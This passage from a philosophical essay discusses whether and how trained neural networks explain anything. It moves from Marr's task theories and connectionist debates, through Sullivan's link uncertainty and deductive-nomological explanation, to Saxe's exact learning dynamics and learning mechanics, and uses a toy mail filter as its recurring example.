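Marr belongs among the explorers even though he is known for demanding a theory before a program, because he demanded a theory of the task and had no established theory of how brains perform it. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divides the solution of a problem into a "theory", which covers what the system computes and why, and an algorithm, which covers how. For example, Euclid's method and counting down from the smaller number are different algorithms for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Someone who understands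 common divisors can see why both work, and a new algorithm would not require a new theory. Marr thought that people had to know what an algorithm was supposed to do before they could devise it, and that stating a goal was not enough. In chess, "take the opponent's king" defines success but does little to describe the problem of achieving it.

Training shows that this order is not necessary, since the mail filter got its weights without anyone having a theory of spam. Marr called a clean theory of a task Type 1, and used Type 2 for cases in which many processes act at once and their interaction is its own simplest description. He would probably not have been impressed by the filter, because he feared that a large program might solve a problem while hiding the decisions that were crucial to a Type 1 theory. Those decisions are even harder to find in a trained network, since nobody made most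 of them consciously.

Marr did not think every problem had a Type 1 theory. He suggested protein folding as a possible exception, in which many forces act on a long molecule and each may be decisive at some moment. Trained networks such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict the final shapes of many proteins accurately without a compact theory of folding. Their success is consistent with Marr's guess but doesn't confirm it, because a compact theory may still exist.

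Marr was also willing to give up elegance in his own field. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in certain simple statistics of brightness. He then found patterns that differ in those statistics and still look the same, so the theory doesn't explain which differences people see. Marr tried to explain this with a messy collection of processes that group edges and spots, and admitted that this was a Type 2 theory.

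Marr considered exploratory programs an inevitable phase for problems such as understanding stories, because researchers could not yet formulate the right questions. He objected to people who overrated what those programs had achieved. By his standard, a program without a theory is interesting only if it works very well. Few programs did in 1977, but many trained networks do now, so by the same standard there is much more reason to study them.

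Connectionists often worked in the opposite order, training a network on a task and then looking for a theory of what it had learned. People associate this reversal with the philosopher Andy Clark, who also asks in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) how a theory of a task, which he calls a competence model, relates to the processing that performs the task. Classical cognitive scientists expect the processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of that theory, but connectionist work departs from this expectation.

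The prize rule, for example, is a competence model of the mail filter with weights 0.6 and −0.2. It describes what the filter does, but the filter contains no copy of the rule and doesn't use it to produce that behavior.

Clark discusses two ways in which a competence model might still fit a network. He calls the first "Newtonian" and finds it in the work of Paul Smolensky. In Smolensky's description, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and its behaviour can look as if it followed hard rules, though it typically departs from them somewhat. The competence model is then an idealised description of part of what the network does, much as Newton's laws describe large bodies whose underlying physics is different. On the second, "rogue" account, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them really does embody the knowledge in the competence model.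 This might be true of a person who multiplies small numbers from memory but uses a learned procedure for large ones.

The difference matters to researchers who train a network first and look for a theory afterwards. They can hope to find a compact theory if some part of the network embodies it. If the theory only approximates the network's behaviour, they may find several approximations that fail in different places, none of which the network uses.

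### Whether an imitation is a theory

Michael McCloskey took a stricter position in *Networks and Theories* (1991). He argued against treating connectionist networks as theories of cognition, or even as simulations of theories, although he accepted that they may help researchers develop theories. His position conflicts with Clark's less than it may appear, because someone who trains a network first and theorises afterwards also accepts that there is no theory yet when training ends.

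Research on reading aloud illustrates the dispute. Many psychologists thought people used two separate procedures, one that applied rules connecting spellings with sounds and another that looked up irregular words such as "yacht" and "colonel" in memory. In 1989, Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland presented a three-layer network that had no word list or pronunciation rules. They claimed it reproduced the behaviour that psychologists had taken as evidence for two procedures.

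If they were right, that behaviour does not prove that people have two procedures, because a system without them behaves in the same way. But this doesn't establish how people read. Nor do the weights show which features of the network made it succeed. It might have worked as well with half the units, or it might have depended on how the researchers turned letters into numbers. A theory of reading has to separate the features that matter from those the researchers chose for convenience, and a successful imitation does not do this.

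In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), Seidenberg defended connectionist networks. He distinguished using a network to implement an existing theory from using connectionism as a source of a few general principles that apply in many domains. In the second case, the principles are the theory, and a particular network only shows what they imply. McClelland had already claimed in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence* (1988) that the approach had led to new classes of explanation for basic findings.

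The argument continued through the 1990s. In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green asked in what sense these networks were theories at all. Goldsmith (1998) replied that Seidenberg had largely answered the question. Green wanted what Seidenberg, following Chomsky, called descriptive theories, which organise experimental data, while Seidenberg wanted explanatory ones.

General principles can explain more than a single imitation can, but only if they rule something out. The principle that connections change to reduce error applies to the mail filter as well as the reading network. It yields no specific predictions about words until someone specifies how the network represents letters and sounds and which words it is trained on. McCloskey's demand therefore still applies to the principles combined with these details.

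Researchers also have to decide whether their model is only the trained network or includes the training. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a later book by Clark, distinguishes a modest reading from a developmentally realistic one. On the modest reading, the trained network resembles the human ability, and training was just a convenient way to program it. On the realistic reading, the training also resembles how people learn.

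Clark favoured the realistic reading for some networks that Jeffrey Elman had trained on sentences. The networks failed when they were trained on simple and complex sentences together from the start, but succeeded when the complex ones were introduced later, and children also tend to hear simpler sentences first. Stich was sceptical, mainly because back-propagation, the usual way of calculating the slopes for each weight, is implausible as an account of learning in the brain. His objection doesn't affect the modest reading, because a network can be informative about how adults read even if nobody learned to read by gradient descent.

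### Evidence that links a network to its target

Natural scientists face the same gap between a program that reproduces a pattern and an explanation of the pattern. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a network is a lack of evidence connecting the two. She calls this lack link uncertainty and considers it a bigger obstacle than people's inability to see how the network works.

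She begins with a simple model from 1971, in which the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. A resident is content if at least 30 per cent of the neighbours belong to the same group, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A resident with eight neighbours therefore needs at least three from the same group to stay. No resident objects to being in the minority, but after several rounds of moves the board is segregated.

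The model is completely transparent, but in 1971 it could not explain the segregation of any actual city, because nobody had evidence that such preferences were why people there moved. Some limited evidence appeared about 20 years later. According to Sullivan, this evidence allowed the model to explain actual segregation, and examining the movements of particular coins more closely would have added nothing.

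Sullivan then compares three trained networks that are about equally opaque. One learned from photographs to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors already knew that the appearance of a mole is good evidence of cancer, so the link between the network and the disease is strong. This holds only for some patients, because most of the training photographs showed white skin.

Another, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions. It predicted schizophrenia unusually well but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests did not help identify patients at risk. If so, the network's predictions partly reflected doctors' decisions about what to test for and were only weakly linked to the causes of disease.

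The last network classified people as gay or heterosexual from their photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it picked the gay person out of a pair 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and the conventions of dating pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. In Sullivan's view, other evidence also counts against the supposed link, so the network explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

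Since the three networks are equally opaque, opacity can't account for the differences between them. This is good evidence that the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. To show that, one would have to compare an opaque network with a readable one whose link to the target was equally good. Sullivan accepts that people need to know something about how a network works, and mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Nobody could have judged its link to wolves without finding out that it relied on the snow.

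Zednik and Boelsen take this objection further and call link uncertainty a special kind of opacity, namely ignorance of the reasons for a network's outputs. That seems to go too far, because a researcher could know exactly which features of a face the network responds to and still not know whether hormones produced them. To find that out, she would have to study people rather than the network.

### What a how-possibly explanation licenses

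Before anyone had tested Schelling's idea in real cities, his model showed that segregation could arise from individual preferences without institutional racism. Such a how-possibly explanation identifies causes or dependencies that could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually explanation identifies those that did.

The inference needs two premises. The first is that condition A leads to outcome B in the model, which people can establish by running it. The second is that A, or something enough like it, could hold in the target. If both are true, A could produce B in the target. This conclusion can refute a claim that B is impossible without some other cause, since one possible route is enough. It also gives researchers a reason to look for A in the world. But it doesn't show that A caused B in any actual case, that removing A would remove B, or how often A produces B.

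The second premise is easy to overlook because running the model does not support it. For Schelling's board, it is plausible that people care a little about who their neighbours are. For the reading network, the premise depends on whether people take it as a model of reading or of learning to read. A brain might well store words and regularities in a single set of connections, so the trained network supports a claim about how reading could work. But if back-propagation is impossible in a brain, it does not support a claim about how children could learn to read.

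Sullivan thinks that Deep Patient also gives how-possibly explanations, because it shows how one could predict many diseases from medical records alone. However, this possibility concerns prediction rather than disease. Schelling's model describes a mechanism that could segregate a city, whereas Deep Patient's accuracy shows that the records contain information about who will develop schizophrenia, without showing how anyone could develop it. People who use trained networks in science should therefore ask whether a how-possibly explanation concerns the phenomenon or only their ability to predict it.

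### Exploring with explanation methods

Sullivan suggests that researchers turn Deep Patient's patterns into hypotheses and test them, for example in clinical trials. They first have to find out what the patterns are. Zednik and Boelsen describe three ways that methods for explaining networks can help with such exploration.

Some methods rank the parts of an input by how much each contributed to an output. For the melanoma network, they could highlight the regions of a picture that led to a diagnosis. If the highlighted regions show freckles, the network is probably unsuitable. If they show a feature that dermatologists had not noticed, that feature may be worth investigating as a new sign of cancer.

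Other methods find small changes to an input that would change the output. A bank customer might learn that the bank's program would have given her a better score if she had earned more. She can rely on this answer because the program determines the score. In science, however, the program only represents the phenomenon being studied. Zednik and Boelsen imagine that Deep Patient's predicted risk of diabetes falls when a patient loses weight and has no sleep apnoea, a disorder of breathing during sleep. Doctors could then investigate whether excess weight causes diabetes mainly in people with sleep apnoea. They could not conclude that it does, because the network may have learned only a correlation.

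The mail filter that learned the link rule shows how such an inference goes wrong. Deleting the link from a stranger's message about a prize causes the filter's output to change from spam to not spam, but the message is still spam from a swindler.

The third use is to find hypotheses about the algorithms in brains. Researchers can approximate a trained network with a short list of rules or a decision tree, and then ask whether people follow something similar. They can also compare the network with the brain directly. Zednik and Boelsen describe a 2016 study by Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues, who used a network trained to recognise objects and a method called representational similarity analysis:

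1. They obtained the patterns of activity that 118 photographs produced in the network and in people's brains.
2. For each of the 6,903 possible pairs of photographs, they calculated how much the two patterns differed.
3. They collected these differences in separate tables for each layer of the network, each region of the brain and each millisecond after a photograph appeared.
4. They checked whether pairs that differed a lot in one table also differed a lot in another.

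The method compares only the tables, so it does not require matching single units with single nerve cells. Cichy and colleagues found that the network captured the stages of human vision in space and time. Their results also suggested that the parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, helps to categorise what people see. Zednik and Boelsen think that later work will probably confirm this hypothesis. The match between tables is weaker evidence about algorithms, because two systems can treat the same pairs of pictures as similar but compute that similarity by different steps.

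Much of this work looks like failure if people judge every network by how well it represents a target. Motesharei proposes other criteria for cases where the target is not yet settled. He would assess an exploratory network primarily by its robustness, its calibration, and the further research it leads to, which he calls investigative yield. A result is robust, in the usual sense, if it survives changes that shouldn't matter, and a network is calibrated if outcomes it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time.

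The mail filter with three inputs fails the robustness test, because the rule it learned depended on its starting weights. Researchers could discover this by training the filter several times, even without knowing which rule was correct.

Passing these tests is not enough for a how-actually explanation. The network trained on dating pictures might produce the same results in every run and accurate probabilities for new pictures from the same websites, but this would not be evidence about hormones. Motesharei argues only that exploratory networks can support conclusions about what is possible, within limits set by theory.

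Investigative yield is hard to assess in advance, because people learn what research a network leads to only after doing some of it. It can also be high when the model is wrong. Physicists learned a great deal about light by testing the ether theory's predictions and finding that they failed.

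## Whether deriving an output explains it

Anyone who knows the mail filter's weights can work out that a friend's message about a school prize will reach the inbox. The weights and the input entail this output, meaning that they make any other output impossible. The same holds for the largest trained network, given its weights, its input and any random numbers it uses. If entailment were enough for explanation, every network's outputs would already have an explanation, and people who complain that nobody can explain these systems would be wrong.

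### The deductive-nomological account

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) is the classic statement of the view that explaining means deducing. Hempel and Oppenheim call the sentence describing a phenomenon the explanandum, and the sentences accounting for it the explanans. The explanans contains general laws and antecedent conditions, which are the particular circumstances. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

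Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. The antecedent conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws entail that the mercury drops at first because the glass expands and gives it more room, then rises because it expands more than the glass did.

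A sound explanation has to meet four conditions:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The sentences in the explanans are true.

On this account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form. They differ only in whether people derive the sentence describing an event before or after it happens. So "the car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed" is an incomplete explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

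The filter's calculation fits the form as follows, with p = 1 if a message contains "prize" and a = 1 if the sender is in the address book:

- Law: for every message, the filter outputs 1 if 0.6p − 0.2a is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- Conditions: for this message, p = 1 and a = 1.
- Explanandum: the filter outputs 0 for this message.

The explanandum follows because 0.6 − 0.2 is less than 0.5. Anyone can test the premises by sending messages, and the premises are true as long as the computer works properly. Only the second condition is doubtful, because the "law" describes a single program on one person's computer.

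### The case that networks are already explainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are explainable however large they are. Their example is an 18-layer medical network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. To explain why it put a certain mammogram in a certain category, one would deduce the classification from all the network's weights and connections, the numbers that encode the picture, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category.

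They argue that complexity cannot stop something from being an explanation. A steel ball on a table moves towards a magnet because magnets attract ferrous metals. Someone could replace that law with several more detailed ones that jointly entail it, and could add the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The result would be harder to follow, but the movement would still follow from laws and circumstances. Erasmus and colleagues call this the indefeasibility thesis, and they apply it to three other accounts as well:

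- An inductive-statistical explanation uses a statistical law to show that something was probable. For the medical network, facts about the training and the pictures would make its high accuracy probable.
- A causal-mechanical explanation traces the causal processes that led to an event and the points where they interacted. In a network, these would be the signals that pass between artificial neurons.
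- A new mechanist explanation shows how entities and their activities regularly produce a phenomenon, as ribosomes and other molecules produce proteins. In a network, the entities would be neurons and layers.

On this view, people lack an understanding of large networks. Understanding something requires both having an explanation and grasping it, so a person can have an explanation of something they do not understand. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. If they are right, developers who choose a more complex network for its accuracy lose some understanding but no explainability.

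This position relies on a very weak notion of explanation, so users can expect little from a network that is explainable in this sense. Suppose someone says that salt dissolved because all salt dissolves in water and because a magician had put a spell on it. Erasmus and colleagues accept that the irrelevant spell makes the explanation worse, but they still count it as an explanation because the conclusion follows from the premises. By the same standard, a complete list of a network's weights explains an output even if most of the weights made no difference to it.

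### Páez's objections

Páez replies to them directly in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI). He thinks their thesis is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was. He thinks it is false for deep networks if an explanation is a true description that someone can give.

One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers. Many settings of the weights are about equally accurate, so people can't tell which one produced the output. This seems wrong about developers, who can read the weights in a file. Nobody could infer the weights from the training data alone, but someone with the file doesn't need to. The objection does apply to outsiders, such as a bank customer whose bank keeps its network secret.

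Páez also points out that even someone who could see all the weights would struggle to relate them to the input's features, because the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. Erasmus and colleagues could accept this and say it concerns understanding.

Páez's objection about laws is more serious. Hempel held that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts is not a law, even if it is true. Páez thinks a description of a trained network is such a list, since it gives the value of one weight after another. Hempel and Oppenheim mention Galileo's law of falling bodies near the earth's surface, which concerns a single planet, and this could support a reply to Páez. But Galileo's law follows from Newton's more general laws and the earth's mass and radius, whereas the statement about the mail filter follows from its weights and the definition of this kind of artificial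 neuron, which outputs 1 exactly when its weighted sum reaches the threshold. That definition was not discovered by experiment, and no experiment could refute it.

Laws of nature are part of the explanation if the thing to be explained is a physical event, such as the message appearing on a screen. The laws of electronics explain why the circuits carry out the arithmetic. But the same laws would hold if the message had gone to the spam folder, and they contain nothing about prizes or address books. The filter's calculation is therefore fully deductive, but it is nomological (based on laws of nature) only in parts that hardly interest someone asking about her mail.

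Páez also rejects the other three accounts. A reliable cat detector will probably recognise the next cat, but its reliability does not show how it recognised any particular one. Erasmus and colleagues had used the statistical account to explain a network's accuracy, and Páez is right that explaining accuracy is different from explaining an output. Against the two causal accounts, he argues that the "signals" between artificial neurons are numbers, so talk of causes among them is only an analogy. Real causal processes occur in the computer's circuits, but different runs of the same program can use different physical parts.

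He would ask for understanding instead of explanations. People show understanding by successfully using what they know, for example by correctly saying what would have happened under other conditions. Both sides accept that a list of weights teaches most people very little, so part of their dispute is about the word "explanation". But some deductions fail to explain even though nobody doubts the laws.

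### The flagpole and its shadow

When the sun is 27 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow about 20 metres long. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can just as easily deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the angle and the same law. This second derivation also meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Philosophers usually credit the example to Sylvain Bromberger.

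The mail filter allows the same reversal. Its four possible sums are 0, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and each comes from a different combination of inputs. So someone who knows the weights and sees a sum of 0.4 can deduce that the message contains "prize" and that its sender is in the address book, but the sum doesn't explain why either is true.

The usual answer to the flagpole problem is that explanations run from causes to effects, and the pole causes the shadow. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that this answer does not strictly apply to trained networks. A program is an abstract specification that many machines can run, and a trained network approximates a mathematical function, and nothing causes a mathematical result such as 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Buijsman therefore considers explanations of networks mathematical. They show how the output would have differed with a different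 input or weight, or how the whole network would have differed with other training data.

This leaves him with a mathematical form of the flagpole problem, because equations have no direction. Some philosophers suggest that the direction comes from uniqueness, because an input fixes the output while many inputs can lead to the same output. The filter's sums show that this isn't always so. Buijsman adds that existing programs find the smallest change in the input that would give a desired output, so the reverse question can have a unique answer even for complicated networks.

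Buijsman's own solution relies on the order of execution. The filter has to read the message before it can calculate the sum. Changing the message could change the sum, but changing the sum in the computer's memory would leave the message as it was. This gives the right direction of explanation for the filter. However, the order of execution belongs to runs on physical machines, which involve causes, so his account is not wholly free of causation. He accepts this, and thinks other mathematical explanations may get their direction from something else.

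A fact can follow from other facts that it does not depend on, so entailment is not sufficient for explanation. Calculating an output from the weights and the input at least avoids this problem, because the output does depend on both.

### The 200-terabyte proof

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². The question was whether every positive whole number could be coloured red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

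There are 2^7825 ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue. That figure has more than 2,300 digits, so no computer could try them all. The researchers split the problem into about a million parts and let a program derive the consequences of partial colourings. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, then 5 has to be blue. If 12 is also blue, then 13 has to be red, because 5, 12 and 13 are also a triple. Every part ended in a contradiction. The full proof took up about 200 terabytes. A person reading 1,500 characters a minute without breaks would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

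The proof is a good test of whether deduction alone explains a result, although the deductive-nomological account doesn't strictly apply, because the theorem is about numbers and not an observable event. Other programs can check each step, so there is little doubt that the theorem is true. But people can't tell from the proof why the limit is 7,825 and not some other number.

Length is only part of the reason a derivation can fail to explain an output. A much simpler example is that among any 13 people, at least two were born in the same month. A computer could prove this by checking all of the roughly 107 trillion ways to assign months to 13 people. A shorter proof is that 12 months allow at most 12 people to have different birth months, so a thirteenth must share one. Only the shorter proof shows that the result depends on there being more people than months. The same reasoning shows that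 among any eight people, at least two were born on the same day of the week.

Erasmus and colleagues could say that the long proofs do explain, although nobody understands them. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, instead thinks that an explanation must be based at least partly on facts and that people must in principle be able to grasp it. He denies that the complete history of an output, including the network, its training and all the data, is an explanation, because it would be too large to grasp. He also points out that putting something in deductive-nomological form achieves little, because some poor explanations have that form.

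The birthday example gives Räz some support, but it also suggests that the reader's limits are only part of the problem. A reader who checked all 107 trillion cases would still have to notice that the numbers of people and months were what mattered. Similarly, someone who followed every multiplication in the medical network would have a complete calculation for one picture, but might not have noticed what made the network classify it as dense tissue.

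### Three questions beginning with "why"

Räz compares explanation in philosophy with what computer scientists call interpretability, which he defines as the problem of understanding the properties of trained networks and similar systems. He thinks both fields need to be clear about what someone is asking. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why it was Adam who ate it, or why he chose an apple and not some pie. For networks, he classifies requests for explanation by what people want to explain and what they use to explain it, which may be the data, the function, the trained network or the way it was optimised.

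For someone who takes the weights as given, the derivation explains why the filter gave this output. It also shows what would have changed the result. If the sender had not been in the address book, the sum would have been 0.6 and the message would have gone to spam. The medical network's calculation provides the same kind of explanation in principle, but a person usually has to rerun the network on altered pictures to learn which changes matter.

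She may instead ask a more general question, such as why the filter never puts messages from people in the address book into the spam folder. The calculation for one message doesn't answer this, but a more general calculation does. When the sender is in the address book, the largest possible sum is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is below the threshold. This is still a deduction from the weights, but it covers every message from these senders and leaves out details that don't affect the result. Such short deductions are rarely possible for large networks. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that the usual methods of explaining such systems piece by piece fail to show how they work as a whole, which people need to know for safety.

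People can sometimes answer this second sort of question without examining the system's weights. In Buijsman's example, people want a system to flag the same share of each of two groups, detect the same share of true cases in each, and clear the same share of the others in each. Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B carry a disease, and that a system flags 80 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of non-carriers in both groups. It then flags 45 per cent of A and 24 per cent of B. These shares could be equal only if the system flagged carriers and non-carriers at the same rate, which would make it useless. Buijsman calls this an explanation by constraint. It explains why no useful system can meet all three demands when the share of true cases differs between the groups, whether people wrote the system or trained it.

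She may also ask why training produced such a network. Deriving an output cannot answer this, because the derivation takes the weights as premises. The mail filter's weights came from the labelled messages, the starting weights and the corrections. Buijsman mentions face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced this to training data made up mainly of lighter-skinned faces, and more representative data reduced the gap. Repeating the original training would have reproduced the weights exactly without showing that the choice of faces was responsible. People could show that by changing the data and retraining.

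The same three questions apply to symbolic programs. MYCIN's rule traces show why it gave a particular recommendation. A physician who wanted to know why it never recommended tetracycline for young children would have to look at its rules as a whole, and to find out why it had such a rule, she would have to ask the people who wrote it.

### Epistemic opacity

Whether a person can answer such questions depends on what she knows as well as on the program. The philosopher Paul Humphreys accounted for this in his 2009 definition of epistemic opacity, which Greif discusses. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature prevents her from ever knowing them all.

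This definition isn't specific to networks. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline was opaque to a student who didn't know the medical reason for it, but not essentially opaque, since a teacher could explain the reason in a minute. The 200-terabyte proof consists entirely of logical steps, but it is essentially opaque to humans if every step matters, as a large network is if every weight matters.

Which elements matter depends on what the person wants to know. Greif notes that people have different interests in a system, and that there is often no universal standard of relevance. A patient who asks whether the medical network was ever tested on women of her age does not need to know any of its weights, while a developer who wants to know why it misreads certain pictures may need to know many of them. It is therefore more informative to say who finds a network opaque, and on which question, than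 to just call it opaque.

### The gap between steps and meaning

Greif distinguishes two sources of opacity. One is complexity, which people can sometimes reduce by simplifying a program or describing it more cleverly. The other is the universality of computers. A small set of basic operations can model anything that people can put into computable form, so the operations reveal little about what people are using them to model.

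For example, the mail filter could control a garden sprinkler without any change to its weights. The first input would be 1 if the soil is dry, the second would be 1 if rain is forecast, and an output of 1 would turn on the sprinkler. The sprinkler would then run when the soil is dry and no rain is forecast. The arithmetic is the same as before, so someone who saw only the calculation could not tell whether it was for filtering mail or watering a garden.

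Conversely, knowing what a program represents doesn't settle which steps it uses, because different sets of steps can perform the same operation, as they can with the prize rule. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Greif compares computational elements to the letters of an alphabet. Unlike a single brushstroke in a painting, which may depict something, a letter has no such meaning until it is part of a word.

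This applies to symbolic programs as much as to networks. Programmers fill the gap with familiar words, as MYCIN's did, but the words can mislead. If an installer connected the boiler program's gas pressure input to the water gauge, the program would still derive "the gas supply is the cause" from its rules without a logical error. The printed chain of rules would look sensible, and an engineer would have to inspect the wiring to find the fault.

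Nobody assigns meanings to the hidden neurons in a trained network, and Greif thinks this makes deep networks especially hard to interpret. He makes an exception for models whose computational elements are supposed to resemble what they model. Researchers who believe that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, for instance, build networks whose structure is meant to match the brain's.

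Hidden neurons sometimes respond to something recognisable, such as the neuron for quotation marks in the OpenAI researchers' sparse network, which is a good reason not to treat the gap as unbridgeable. But the researchers could identify that neuron only because they knew which characters the input numbers stood for. If the same numbers had encoded musical notes, the neuron would have detected a note, even though every multiplication would have been the same.

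## Deducing how networks learn and perform

To explain why training produced certain weights, a deduction has to start from the learning algorithm and the training data. Replaying every training step would be such a deduction, but a very long and uninformative one. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a much shorter one, which predicts the order in which a simple kind of network learns the patterns in its data. The main idea can be explained with only two weights.

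### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is ab times the input. Its only training example has input 1 and desired output s, which I will call the target. If the loss is ½(s − ab)², its slope is −b(s − ab) for a and −a(s − ab) for b. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope. When the learning rate is small, the steps blend into a smooth motion:

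da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The squares a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so weights that start equal stay equal. In that case the product u = ab equals a², and it obeys a single equation:

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the remaining error, so learning slows as the output approaches the target. The factor u also makes learning slow at the beginning. With a target of 1 and a starting product of 0.01, u grows at a rate of about 0.02. Halfway to the target, it grows at a rate of 0.5, about 25 times as fast, although the error is only half as large.

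To solve the equation, one puts everything that contains u on one side, which gives dt = du/[2u(s − u)]. Integrating from the starting value u₀ gives the time needed to reach any value u:

t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

At u = s/2, when the target is half learned, this simplifies to t = (1/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]. With u₀ = 0.01, a target of 1 takes ½ ln 99, or about 2.3. A target of 0.25 takes 2 ln 24, or about 6.4. The network takes almost three times as long to get halfway to the smaller target, even though that target is closer to the starting point.

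| Time | Product for target 1 | Product for target 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

With a single weight w, the equation would be dw/dt = s − w. Starting from 0.01, w would be halfway to either target at about time 0.7. The large difference in timing between the targets therefore depends on having two weights in a row, each of which can only grow quickly once the other has grown. Only replaying the training steps of the two-weight network would not show this.

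### From two weights to many

Saxe and colleagues applied the result to linear networks with an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer. Neurons in a linear network add up their weighted inputs and have no threshold. Singular value decomposition, a standard method of linear algebra, splits the correlations between inputs and desired outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. In data about living things, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants, which differ in many properties, and a weak one might separate robins from canaries. Under suitable conditions, each pattern has its own a and b and follows the equation above, so the network learns to tell animals from plants well before it can tell robins from canaries.

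The derivation relies on several simplifications:

- The neurons are linear, so the network can't compute anything that a single layer of weights couldn't.
- The inputs are uncorrelated with one another and vary equally.
- The learning rate is small, and every step uses all the training examples.
- The starting weights are small, match in size between the two layers, and line up with the patterns in the data, so that the patterns don't interfere with each other.

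Real training usually violates all of these conditions. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared their formula with simulations of networks that started from small random weights. The data had 32 items with 1,000 features each, and the items were related like the branches of a tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both linear networks and networks whose neurons had a curved, nonlinear response. They warned that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

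A linear network is an explanatory model of other networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes it as a tractable model of how depth affects learning, because extra layers change how a linear network learns without changing what it can represent. Psychologists have also used it to model people. *Neural networks* (2023), a survey, reports that a later analysis by Saxe and others qualitatively reproduced much of how children's concepts develop, including that children learn broad distinctions before fine ones. This is only a how-possibly explanation, since other kinds of learning might produce the same order.

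### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that results of this kind are growing into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. The paper, which 14 researchers published in April 2026, draws on five bodies of work:

1. Solvable cases, such as deep linear networks. Another is a network whose weights move so little during training that its output changes almost in proportion to them.
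2. Limits, such as a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Physicists derive the gas laws in a similar way, by imagining infinitely many particles.
3. Simple laws found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, on which the loss falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the amount of computation.
4. Theories of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of neurons.
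5. Similarities between networks that people built and trained differently. For example, image generators with different layouts can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

In one experiment on the second point, a small network learned to imitate another network with three neurons. When the researchers multiplied the learner's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of those three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy, and they first understood the difference by studying infinitely wide networks.

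The scaling laws are much less deductive. If the loss fell as the network's size to the power −0.1, for example, halving the loss would take a network 1,024 times as large. But people find the exponent by training networks of several sizes and fitting a line. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic cases from the data and the layout, and list this among their ten open problems. So part of the evidence for a deductive theory is a set of regularities that people found by exploring and still can't deduce. Physics has often developed in this order. Kepler, for example, found his laws of planetary motion before Newton derived them from more general ones.

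Learning mechanics is supposed to predict coarse quantities, such as the loss or the average movement of the weights, in typical cases rather than give worst-case guarantees. Simon and colleagues want it to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments can test. They also want a single account of the training process, the hidden layers and the final weights that is simple enough to be illuminating. The theory should be useful to engineers, and its limits should be stated.

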